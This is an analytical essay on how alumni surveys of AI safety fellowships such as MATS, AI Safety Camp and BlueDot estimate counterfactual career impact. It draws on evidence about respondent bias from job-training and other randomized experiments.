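# Alumni surveys as a measure of what AI safety fellowships change

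## What an alumni survey of a fellowship tries to measure

An AI safety fellowship is a selective training program for people who want to work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. It lasts weeks or months and typically provides a mentor, a stipend and a group of peers. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), for example, has 631 alumni. Its next cohort will spend twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, starting in January 2027. Fellows will receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a budget for computing. Applicants submit a general application, go through a round of evaluations and are reviewed by mentors. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants to its research phase.

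Programs often report where their alumni end up. According to MATS, 75% of those who graduated before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This placement rate would be just as high if the program had picked people who were already entering the field and taught them nothing. So programs also ask alumni what would have happened without the program.

Funders have a reason to care whether a fellowship brings in people who would not otherwise have joined the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports MATS and many similar programs. The first aim in its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is to help new people start working on those risks. Asya is a grantmaker on the team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025. Her *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* compares spending a little time on safety work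 directly with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of the friend's life. The second option looks far better, but only if the friend would not have entered the field anyway.

In 2020 and 2023, the team surveyed people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Asya reports that in 2023, 60% of respondents named, without prompting, a program or organization the team was funding among their top four influences. This is evidence of influence, which is weaker than counterfactual impact, because someone who credits a program with getting her into the field might have entered it by another route.

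### The effect on one person

Economists write a program's counterfactual impact on a person as Y1 − Y0. Y1 is the person's outcome with the program, such as income or number of papers published, and Y0, the counterfactual, is the same person's outcome without it. For a fellowship, the outcome is usually 1 if the person works in AI safety on a given date and 0 otherwise. If a safety researcher would be writing software at a bank without the program, its impact on her is 1 − 0 = 1. If she would be in safety research either way, the impact is 1 − 1 = 0.

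No one can observe both Y1, a person's outcome if she attends the fellowship, and Y0, her outcome if she doesn't. We can observe only Y1 for someone who attended and only Y0 for a rejected applicant. Statisticians deal with this by comparing groups and estimating an average effect. An alumni survey takes the simpler approach of asking alumni to imagine their own Y0.

In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, a book on job-training and welfare programs, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) call survey answers of this kind participant evaluations. They distinguish these from customer satisfaction, where respondents judge quality without comparing it to what would have happened otherwise. When MATS scholars rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.2 out of 10, they were reporting satisfaction, so we can't infer anything about Y0 from the rating. Participant evaluations are appealing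 mostly because they are cheap. Smith and colleagues quote Robert Schoeni's remark that thousands of programs will never be able to afford a high-quality evaluation, though many of them can and do survey their participants.

Programs usually want to know what share of the alumni now working in AI safety would not be there without the program. In symbols, this is the proportion with Y0 = 0 among those with Y1 = 1. For example, a hypothetical program has 100 alumni, 60 of whom now work in AI safety. If 24 of those 60 would be doing something else had the program not existed, the share is 24/60, or 40%.

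This share can differ from the program's average effect, because some of the 40 alumni outside the field might have been in it if the program had not put them off. If there are 4 such people, the program raised the number of its alumni in the field by 24 − 4 = 20. Such people do exist. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey described the experience as slightly negative overall and wrote that it had "slowed down my interest and involvement" (though not only through MATS's fault). MATS learned of this because it asked about negative effects, which a program will miss if it asks only how its successes came about.

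### Four effects that one question can blur

A fellowship can bring someone into the field who would otherwise have stayed out (an entry effect), or bring someone in sooner who would have joined anyway (acceleration). It can also improve a person's work or steer them into a different role, such as research instead of engineering. A program may do several of these for the same person, and an alumna asked whether it "made a difference" could answer yes because of any one of them.

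Alumni report very different effects. One person whom Asya quotes had received a career grant and a fellowship in AI governance, and expected that they would have "eventually found [their] way into AI governance work regardless", but much more slowly. By this account, the support sped up their entry into the field but did not determine whether they entered. A respondent to the MATS survey would probably have taken a role outside technical research without the program, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the good.

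The measured effect of a fellowship can depend heavily on the survey question. Suppose an alumna, Lena, finishes a fellowship in late 2024 and starts at a safety organization in January 2025. In a June 2026 survey, she says, "I would have got here a year later." Without the program she would have started in January 2026, so she would have been in the field by the time of the survey either way. The entry effect is zero and the acceleration effect is twelve months.

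Suppose the program had instead surveyed Lena in June 2025 and asked whether she would be working in AI safety at that time without the program. The correct answer would be no, and the program would count her as an entrant, even though only the survey date had changed. Programs that survey alumni soon after graduation will therefore tend to count people whose entry they only sped up as people they added to the field, unless they also ask about timing.

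The value of a one-year acceleration depends on which years of work one thinks will matter. If Lena would go on to work in the field for thirty years, starting a year earlier is worth roughly a thirtieth of an entry. Someone who thinks that only the next five years of safety work will count, because AI is developing so fast, would put it at a fifth. Alumni cannot settle that disagreement, but a program has to take a position on it before adding accelerations and entries together.

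The effects can also be hard to separate within a single answer. MATS let alumni choose several descriptions of its influence on the same outcome. One alumnus, who had organized two conferences, chose "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise" and also reported that MATS had sped the outcome up, both by less than and by more than six months. Read literally, these cannot all be true, since MATS could not have sped up an event that would never have happened without it. The alumnus may have been thinking of each conference separately, or may have been unsure and marked every possibility, so whoever analyzes the survey has to guess.

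### The person and the role

Y1 − Y0 describes what happened to the alumnus, which doesn't tell a funder what happened to the field. A placement adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there anyway and the role would not otherwise have gone to somebody equally good. If an equally good runner-up would have taken the job, the program has only changed who does the work.

Of the 24 alumni who would not be in the field without the invented program, 6 founded organizations or became independent researchers, so they did not compete with anyone for the post. The other 18 took advertised jobs. For 12 of those jobs, the employer could have hired an equally good candidate instead. The other 6 jobs would have stayed empty. Leaving aside the 4 alumni whom the program put off, it added 6 + 6 = 12 people to the field. The program can therefore truthfully report 60 placements, 24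 alumni who would not be in the field without it, and 12 additions.

This count simplifies real cases. The runner-up for a fellow's job may take another safety job that would have stayed empty, in which case the program has still added someone indirectly. If the runner-up would have been weaker in the job, the gain is the difference between the two people's work, which is less than one person's full contribution. The condition on the role can also apply to founders and independent researchers, because the grant they live on might have funded someone else.

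Alumni can speak only to the condition on the person. They know what other offers they had and how serious they were about the field beforehand, but they rarely know who came second for their job, which the employer does know. In the invented program, even if all alumni answered honestly and accurately, the organizers would arrive at a figure of 24, double the true addition of 12.

### What each kind of question can identify

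Questions to alumni come in five main formats. The table assumes that respondents answer accurately. None of the five reveals anything about replacement.

| Question | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What would you have done instead? | The alternative activity, including a different role | How long the alternative would have lasted |
| Would this outcome have happened? | Entry, or whether a particular job or paper would exist | Timing and quality |
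| How much sooner did it happen? | Acceleration | Whether it would have happened at all |
| How much better was it? | Better work | How to add the gains up across people |
| Would you have come for less pay? | What the program was worth to the participant | The outcome without the program |

At the start of its 2023–24 winter program, MATS gave scholars the prompt "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". About a fifth said they would be at a technology company outside alignment. But the prompt covers only one winter, and an engineer who spent it at such a company might have joined a safety organization in the spring.

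The answers also depend on what the respondent imagines being different. Without MATS, one scholar would have done the Astra Fellowship, a program run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, and "if that didn't exist either", PhD research. Removing MATS alone would change little for this person, but removing both programs would change more. If two fellowships are each other's fallback, their surveys could correctly show that each has almost no effect, even though closing both would do the field considerable harm. According to Opportunity Desk, applicants for a MATS residency explain in the 2026 application what they would do if they did not get a place, which means imagining that the program still runs and someone else has the seat.

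When a survey asks whether an outcome would have happened without the program, the meaning of the answer depends largely on how precisely the organizers name the outcome. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012) collects examples from American employment programs. Evaluators of one large training scheme asked participants whether it had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job", yes or no. A yes could mean that participants got a job they otherwise wouldn't have, got one sooner, or did their job better.

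Smith and colleagues instead propose asking participants for the percent chance that they would be employed today if they had not participated. If the question said "working in AI safety" in place of "employed", all 100 alumni of the invented program could answer it. If they judged correctly, their answers would average 40%, because 36 of the alumni in the field and 4 of those outside it would have been there without the program. Subtracting 40% from the actual 60% gives an average effect of 20 percentage points, which already accounts for the discouraged alumni. Alumni who are unsure can also express how unsure they are. To learn about timing, the organizers would still have to repeat the question for several dates.

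Questions about timing can also be vague. In another example from Smith and colleagues, participants in a Connecticut welfare program agreed or disagreed with the statement "I went to work sooner than I would have", but their answers didn't show how much sooner. MATS offered alumni two brackets, under and over six months, so Lena's twelve months would fall into the same bracket as a delay of ten years. The MATS options for quality, such as "somewhat higher", have no unit, so two alumni who choose the same one may mean quite different things.

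The question about pay is the least direct measure of what alumni would have done without the program. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Organizers can use such answers to set pay, as MATS did when it cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after an earlier survey. But the answers don't show how much the program changed someone's path. A person willing to do research unpaid for months might have reached the field regardless, or she might have accepted those terms because she saw no other way in, in which case the program had a large effect on her.

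## What alumni are asked and how their answers become impact figures

### The 2024 MATS survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

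Since finishing MATS, 54% of alumni had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. When MATS asked how it had helped with these applications, 49% of alumni credited better research or technical skills, 38% credited a stronger record to show employers, and 8% said MATS had not contributed. The 8% is not the share who would have got the job without MATS, because an alumna who would have been hired anyway can still truthfully say that the program improved her skills.

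MATS asked alumni whether the program had negative effects on the outcomes they had listed, such as publications "worse than counterfactual". Many reported none. One alumnus reported a slightly worse relationship with a PhD supervisor, and another said they would have learned more engineering by staying in a previous job. MATS published a selection of these comments but no count, so readers cannot subtract the harms from the benefits.

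In the MATS survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. It also reports that 10% said the program had sped the publication up by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the quality "much higher".

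The 78% can hardly be a share of all respondents, because that would be 56 people and only about 49 had published anything. If it is a share of those 49, about 38 people gave one of the two answers, which is 53% of all respondents.

MATS also published only a combined figure for "possibly" and "probably", which makes it hard to tell how strong the claim is. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication would not exist without MATS, and "probably" means 80%. We would then expect about 11 of the 38 people to have published because of MATS if they all chose "possibly", and about 30 if they all chose "probably".

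### The alumni who did not answer

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and the resulting error is called non-response bias. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a MATS survey than those who work in it, so the share of respondents working in alignment is probably higher than the share among all alumni.

If the 72 respondents are 46% of the alumni, there are about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them did not answer. Of the respondents, 56 were working in alignment. The share for all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56/157), if none of the other 85 were working in alignment, to 90% (141/157), if all of them were.

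The same calculation for publications starts from the 38 people above. Between 38 and 123 of the 157 alumni, or 24% to 78%, would say that a publication possibly or probably depended on MATS. These bounds depend on 38 being the right count and on MATS having calculated its response rate over all alumni of the four programs. They are wide because they allow for any answer from the alumni who didn't respond.

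A program can narrow the bounds on its employment figure by looking up where its alumni work. MATS said in 2024 that it was doing this for each alumnus because its survey data were incomplete. Its more recent figure of 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026 suggests that alumni who didn't respond were not very different from those who did. But nobody can look up what an alumnus would have done without MATS, so the bounds on the publication answer stay wide.

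It isn't clear which way non-response distorts that answer. The alumni who keep in touch with MATS may include many who were committed to the field before they applied and would have published anyway.

### Other questions MATS has asked

The answers to the question about winter plans, which MATS asked its 2023–24 scholars at the start of the program, are less flattering. Without MATS, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 13% said they would have taken classes. MATS told scholars to pick one category but describes the results as allowing multiple responses. The share who would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway is therefore 37% if each scholar picked one category, or between 24% and 37% if they could pick several.

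MATS could improve or speed up these scholars' research, but it did not bring them into alignment research. Their answers are compatible with the 78% on publications, because a scholar who would have done alignment research that winter anyway might have written a different paper. She can truthfully say that her MATS paper would not exist without MATS, even if she would have published just as much otherwise.

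In the earlier survey that led MATS to cut its stipend, 35% of alumni said they would have come for free, compared with 30% in 2024. When MATS asked some of those who had named low amounts to explain, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to return to, and the free housing, food and office. Other funding suggests that a person had another way into the field, while savings show only that they could afford to come. MATS notes that alumni answer with hindsight and that the survey leaves out people who didn't attend because the stipend was too low.

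MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's internal data written to inform its autumn 2026 admissions. It gives no response rate and cautions that the survey was opt-in and skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

Its written conclusions also don't match its data. According to the page on alumni outcomes, "Professional connections from MATS" and "Strengthened resume" dominate the list of ways MATS helped. In the table on the same page, the most common answer is increased research or technical skill, with 32 respondents, ahead of a stronger résumé (30) and connections (24). The broader claim that contacts and credentials together outweigh skills still holds, especially counting the 21 people who named a reference from their mentor.

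The employment figures are more puzzling. The share working at AI safety organizations is "50–80%+" across cohorts in the text, but 83% to 100% in the table, which covers 106 of the respondents. The table also lists 94% of the latest cohort at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Someone on a lab's safety team could fall into both categories, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone does. These percentages can't be used as placement rates until MATS explains the categories.

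### Four conversion rates for one camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organizers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess the camp. Arb tried to estimate the share of participants who became safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

Arb surveyed 249 participants from all the camps, and 24 replied. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. Because so few people replied, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 had no AI publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Arb judged that 8 had plausibly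 changed course.

Arb assumed about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The last column of the table applies those assumptions to each of the four rates.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Rate | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | $3,600–$18,000 |
| The same four, if the camp converted no one who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | $37,000–$187,000 |
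| Participants who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | $2,900–$14,000 |
| Those among them who plausibly changed course | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | $7,600–$38,000 |

The highest cost is about 65 times the lowest. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable rate and settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. This gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher. The summary reports only the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000, which pair the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. Arb offers no evidence that a richer camp converts more people, which would justify these pairings.

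Arb found that the camp compared favorably with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund for people to learn AI safety skills, which cost about $53,000 per person per year. At a rate of 7.9%, this holds across the whole range of budgets, but at 1.6% it holds only if the budget is near the bottom of the range.

Career tracking solves the problem of non-response, since Arb could look up people who ignored the survey, but it doesn't show what alumni would have done without the camp. The figure of 21 attributes every first-time publisher to the camp, although, as Arb acknowledges, the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. Removing experienced researchers corrects for this only roughly, because it still counts newcomers who were heading for the field anyway and excludes machine-learning researchers who switched to safety because of the camp. Both figures also miss people who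 took jobs where they don't publish.

Arb has a conflict of interest beyond the commission. It names one of its co-founders, Gavin Leech, as a typical example of the respondents for whom the camp was pivotal. There were only four such respondents (Arb elsewhere says five), so he makes up a quarter of the survey result. Arb discloses both conflicts, and its preferred estimate of 7.9% comes from the career tracking, not the survey.

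### Using what people wrote when they applied

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had better information about what its participants were doing beforehand. For its 2022 alignment course, it made 342 offers at a cost of roughly £440 per student. From the applications, it judged that 18 of the people offered places were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it searched for the group online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

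Of the 105 alumni, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot counts these people as accelerated. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, but its conclusion credits the course with all of them.

The course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 new entrants. Taking account of what people had planned reduces the number of entrants to 20 and raises the cost of each to £7,500, about five times as much.

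People write applications before they know how their careers will turn out, which is an advantage, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Some of the 85 may have claimed an interest in AI safety careers to get a place, and may have entered the field only because of the course, which would make 20 too low. It could also be too high, because some of the 20 might have entered the field without BlueDot. All of them were curious enough to apply for a course on AI alignment, and public interest in AI surged between 2022 and 2024.

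### Splitting the credit

Impact Academy tried to put a number on how much of each person's change it had caused. In 2022–23 it ran Future Academy, a six-month program for students and early-career professionals that covered AI alongside other global problems. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* gives each fellow a score for expected career contribution before and after the program. The highest score anyone received was 10, for someone in a junior-level role in a priority area or with more than a 10% chance of reaching a score of 100. The formula is:

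impact = (score after − score before) × share of the change due to the program

Staff ask the fellow, and themselves, how much credit the program deserves, then set its share at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. For example, if a fellow's score rises from 2 to 10 and the program gets 10% of the credit, its impact is (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8.

The score before the program is not the counterfactual, because people's plans change over six months anyway. The share has to correct for this. If a fellow rises from 2 to 10 but would have reached 6 without the program, half of her rise is due to the program. The formula then gives 8 × 0.5 = 4, which is correct because 10 − 6 = 4. But choosing the correct share requires already knowing that she would have reached 6, so the formula only turns a guess about the counterfactual into a score.

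The result is also very sensitive to the guess about how much credit the program deserves. Future Academy's total was 22.8 points, at a cost of about $10,000 per point, and around four fellows accounted for most of it. If those four each rose from 1 to 10 and the program was given half the credit, they would contribute 18 points. If the program deserved only a tenth of the credit for them, they would contribute 3.6 points, the total would fall to 8.4, and each point would cost about $27,000.

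Nothing in the formula makes the shares of credit claimed by different programs add up to 100%. If three programs each claim half the credit for one person's career change, together they claim 150% of it.

Double counting can also happen when every program estimates its own counterfactual impact correctly. For example, a student might take an introductory course and then do a fellowship. If she would have given up on AI safety without the course, and also without the fellowship, each program's impact is one researcher, even though closing both would lose the field only one researcher in total. Each figure is fine for deciding whether to keep that program, but a funder who adds them together will count her twice.

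Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, may be a real example of an organization that needed two programs to exist. One respondent to the 2024 survey by MATS wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". AI Safety Camp's organizers count two founders of Apollo and four jobs there among their alumni's achievements, in a list that Arb Research quotes.

Many alumni have done more than one fellowship. Among 647 people whose LinkedIn profiles listed one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other. Nine people had gone directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp. The true overlap is probably larger, because people tend to leave less prestigious programs off their profiles.

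### What programs publish now

Most programs publish less than the ones described so far. Of 17 AI safety training programs in 2026, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures, and only one had published a full cost per outcome. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. None had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, though Future Academy, which was not among the 17, had made a small attempt. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni are in AI safety, but only in recruitment posts. AI Safety Camp, which has one of the smaller budgets, was the only program that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail but has not released the results.

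ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work. All 26 people who completed the course in June 2026 filled in a survey on the last day, which asked how long they would have needed to learn the material on their own. The average was 9.6 weeks, which ARENA compares with the five weeks of the program. But the 9.6 weeks is the sum of estimates for only the four taught weeks, since participants spent the fifth on projects, so the time saved is closer to 5.6 weeks than 4.6.

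This question makes sense only if people would otherwise have studied the material by themselves. One participant wrote that the main benefit was not speed, but that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Without the program, that person might never have learned the material, and an estimate in weeks can't represent that.

A survey on the last day also comes before most career effects have had time to appear. Six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but ARENA says all six had their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about through ARENA or the office that hosts it. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had yet been hired.

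After public criticism of the field's evaluations, ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, published an impact assessment in 2026 that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to alumni who did not reply, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. It has no comparison group yet but aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. MATS is working on an update to its 2024 analysis.

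## Whether alumni can know, and will report, what would have happened

To say whether she would be in AI safety without the fellowship, an alumna has to remember where she was heading beforehand, imagine how things would have gone from there, compare that with what happened, and decide what to tell the organizers. Each step can introduce errors that overstate or understate the program's effect.

Researchers have measured most of these errors in other settings, such as job training, university courses and business competitions. The 2024 MATS survey shows non-response and occasional contradictory answers, but it can't show how much alumni misremember or give flattering answers, because that requires a benchmark, such as an earlier answer from the same person or a group that did not attend. We are therefore mostly inferring from other settings that fellows make these errors too.

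### Remembering the earlier situation

Recall bias is error caused by people misremembering their earlier plans, skills or circumstances. Michael Conway and Michael Ross demonstrated it in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), which Smith and colleagues describe in detail. Conway and Ross recruited students from a large psychology course who were interested in a three-week study skills class, and randomly assigned them to the class or a waiting list. The class had no significant effect on grades, but the students who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list and expected better grades.

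After the class, these students rated their study skills about the same as students on the waiting list did, so they did not exaggerate their current skills. But when Conway and Ross asked them to recall how they had rated themselves before the class, they remembered a lower rating than the one they had given. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. Conway and Ross concluded that the students assumed a study-skills class must improve study skills, and that they used this assumption to fill in a hazy memory of where they had started.

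A MATS alumna who believes in research mentorship could likewise remember herself as a worse researcher than she was. She may also remember her motivation to work on AI risk as stronger than it was. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) cites studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. An alumna who now works full-time on AI risk may feel that she always meant to, even if she applied out of curiosity. If she made both errors, she would overstate what the program did for her skills and understate its part in bringing her into the field.

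Programs already hold the records they would need to measure alumni's recall bias. MATS could ask its 2023–24 scholars today what they had been planning for that winter and compare their answers with those they gave at the start of the program.

### Imagining the alternative

Even an alumna who remembers her earlier situation perfectly doesn't know what would have happened without the program, because her life would have changed anyway. Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, tested whether people distinguish their earlier situation from the counterfactual. They surveyed 81 graduate students, who had spent an average of about two and a half years in their programs, and had them rate their research ability from 1 to 7. Half also rated their ability before the degree, and the other half rated the ability they would have now if they had never enrolled.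 The average was 3.17 for ability before the degree and 3.10 for ability without it. Lam and Valencia suspect that students could not imagine the hypothetical and reported their starting ability instead.

Students may still have distinguished, to some extent, between what they knew before the degree and what they would know had they never enrolled. Someone who never enrolled might have learned little about research in those years, and then the two answers should be nearly the same. The groups were also small. The students' answers implied a gain of 1.20 points since the start of the degree and 0.95 points compared with never enrolling, and the confidence interval allows a true gap between these figures of up to 0.63.

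What fellows were doing before a fellowship can be very different from what they would have done without it. A software engineer who assumes she would otherwise have stayed in her old job overlooks the chance that she would have moved into AI safety by another route.

Alumni can also be unaware of some of what the program did for them. If a mentor privately recommends a fellow to a hiring manager, the fellow will think she got the interview on her own merits. The employer may even exist because of the program. If Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, as one respondent claimed, an alumnus who says he would have got his job there anyway is wrong, however strong a candidate he was. These errors make a program look less effective than it is.

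### Judging the difference

Some people who are asked how something changed their opinion just state their opinion. In 2017, a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. According to Graham and Coppock, 29% said more likely. They argue that many of these voters were using the question to say that they supported Moore, not to report a change. In Graham and Coppock's own experiments, people exaggerated changes substantially less when they were allowed to state their opinion first.

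Fellows may do something similar. An alumna who loved MATS may tick the box for "it changed my career" to show her appreciation, particularly if the survey gives her no other way to do so.

Other alumni may take too much credit themselves. A researcher remembers the months she spent on a paper better than the five-minute conversation in which her mentor suggested its key idea. She may honestly conclude that she would have written it without the fellowship.

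### Deciding what to say

Social-desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It could push fellows' answers in either direction. An alumna can look talented and committed by saying she would have succeeded without the program, or look as if she used her place well by crediting the program with several papers.

Sycophancy, or telling the organizers what alumni think they want to hear, biases the reported effect only upward. It is closely related to what survey researchers call courtesy bias. Fellows have more reason for it than most survey respondents, because organizers and mentors may later give them references, funding or introductions. An alumna who is still applying for jobs may not want them to read that the program made no difference. She may also believe in the program and know that its funders will see the results.

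The existence of these incentives doesn't show how many alumni act on them. An anonymous survey would weaken the incentive to please a particular mentor, but it would also prevent the program from comparing people's answers with their applications or later careers.

### The job-training experiment

The best test of whether participants can judge a program's effect on them comes from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), once the main US job training program for disadvantaged people. From late 1987 to 1989, evaluators randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, allowing about two-thirds to enter the program and keeping the rest as a control group. In a follow-up survey about 18 months later, people who had taken part in the program answered a yes-or-no question about whether it had helped them get a job or perform better on the job.

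Smith and colleagues compared the answers with the effects the experiment measured. The effects in the table cover the 18 months after assignment. The third column gives the change in total earnings, and the last gives the change in the share of people who had any job during that time.

| Group | Said the program helped | Effect on earnings | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | +3 points |
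| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | +3 points |
| Young men (16–21) | 67% | −$777 | +1 point |
| Young women (16–21) | 72% | −$45 | +4 points |

The earnings estimates are imprecise, and only the one for adult women is clearly different from zero. But the young men had the worst results on all eight measures of earnings and employment that Smith and colleagues examined, and they were still more positive than either group of adults.

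Four groups are too few to establish much, so Smith and colleagues also estimated effects for smaller groups and for individuals. They first used the experiment to predict each participant's gain, based on characteristics such as schooling and work history. People with larger predicted gains were no more likely to say that the program had helped.

The second method assumes that the program did not change how people ranked by earnings. Without the program, a woman at the 75th percentile of earnings among those offered it would then have earned as much as a woman at the 75th percentile of the control group. The difference between their earnings, $938, is her estimated gain. The correlation between estimated gains and positive answers was 0.77 for adult women, close to zero for adult men, and negative for young people of both sexes.

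The correlation for adult women may mean that they could judge the program's effect. It could also have arisen if they judged the program simply by how much they were earning, because the estimated gains in this group were generally larger for women who earned more.

Smith and colleagues point out that the ranking assumption also implies that JTPA improved employment for at most a few percent of participants. Yet well over half in every group said the program had helped. Without that assumption, the program could have helped more people into work while keeping others out, because the experiment measures only the net change.

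### Lay scientists or different goals

Smith and colleagues think that participants behave as "lay scientists" who try to estimate the program's effect. Working out what would have happened without the program is hard, so participants use shortcuts. They may look at how things turned out, compare life before and after the program, or rely on a theory, such as that expensive training must do more good than cheap training.

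The data fit all three. Participants were more likely to say the program had helped if their earnings afterwards were high or had risen. They were also more positive if they had received classroom or on-the-job training, which generally cost the most, than if they had received only help looking for work.

Before-and-after comparisons are especially misleading for job training. People's earnings tend to dip shortly before they enter a program, perhaps because they have just lost a job, and would partly recover without the program. A participant who credits the program with the whole recovery will overestimate its effect.

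The rival explanation is that participants judge well but might value other things, such as a more pleasant job, better prospects in five years, or the training itself. The question also covered performing better on the job, which could happen without any change in employment. On this view, a participant can truthfully say that JTPA helped her even if it had no effect on whether she worked or how much she earned in the first 18 months.

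This explanation does not easily explain the answers of people who earned nothing in those 18 months. Smith and colleagues found that more than half of them in each of the four groups still said the program had helped. It is hard to see how the program could have helped them get a job or do one better, unless they were thinking of jobs they expected to have later.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence for the lay-scientist view than it appears, because if JTPA had helped everybody by the same amount, even perfect judges' answers could not have correlated with the size of the effect. The measured effects did not vary much between subgroups, and the estimates were noisy. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that participants may have valued other outcomes, but still conclude that answers of this type are very poor substitutes for a rigorous estimate.

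### Other programs and other questions

In their 2021 book, Smith and colleagues add two more experiments. The National Supported Work Demonstration gave intensive work experience to groups such as high-school dropouts and former prisoners. Participants' answers about whether it had prepared them for a regular job were essentially unrelated to the predicted effects. In the other experiment, on Connecticut's welfare program Jobs First, they found a modest positive relationship, particularly among older participants.

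Smith and colleagues suspect that the question's wording explains the difference. Jobs First participants were asked whether they had gone to work sooner than they otherwise would have. That is more precise than asking whether a program helped, and it concerns something largely under participants' control. This is mildly encouraging for fellowships that ask about acceleration. But the programs and participants also differed, and three experiments are too few to separate these causes.

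The most favorable evidence comes from counterfactual self-estimation, a method that Mueller, Gaus and Rech proposed in 2014. Participants rate their current state, then rate what it would be if they had not taken part, and the evaluator subtracts one rating from the other. In the first trial, people browsed a website about climate-friendly shopping for about ten minutes and reported how they intended to behave. According to Lam and Valencia, the effect calculated from participants' own estimates differed by 43% from the effect calculated with a non-randomized control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups averaged only 36 people.

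Two of the method's inventors, Mueller and Gaus, later ran a much better test. *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (2018) describes 40 small randomized trials with 800 people in total, half of whom watched a seven-minute video about organ donation. On average, viewers' own estimates of its effect were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than the effect measured against the control group (95% confidence interval: 0.32 smaller to 0.08 larger). Viewers therefore showed no clear tendency to exaggerate, but the interval also allows for an underestimate of 0.32 standard deviations, which is as large as the video's whole effect on attitudes.

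Seven minutes is also too short for much else to change, so viewers' opinions before the video were almost exactly what they would have been without it. Viewers could therefore answer correctly by remembering their earlier opinions, and Mueller and Gaus acknowledge that they may have done this. An alumna who did the same two years after a fellowship would ignore everything else that had happened in that time.

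A business competition is closer to a fellowship, since it selects its winners and gives them a lot of support. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed people in a randomized experiment where winners received an average of $50,000. He asked winners to estimate the percent chance that they would be running a firm if they had not won, and the number of employees and monthly sales they would have. Winners overestimated how much the prize had improved each of these outcomes. Their answers also could not be used to identify which groups had benefited most.

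McKenzie asked explicitly about the counterfactual and named precise outcomes, so vague wording cannot explain these errors. The participants who did not win were reasonably accurate about how much a prize would have raised their chance of running a firm, but they greatly overestimated how much it would have helped their firm grow.

### From trainees to fellows

Fellows have some advantages over JTPA participants in judging what a program changed for them. AI safety is a small field, so an alumna may know most of the organizations that could have hired her and which other programs had offered her a place. It is also easier to answer a question about one paper or one job than to say whether training "helped". Fellowships may also have larger effects than JTPA did, and it is easier to notice that a program changed your career than that it slightly raised your earnings. But the prize in McKenzie's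 experiment had a large effect on whether people ran a firm, and the winners still overestimated that effect.

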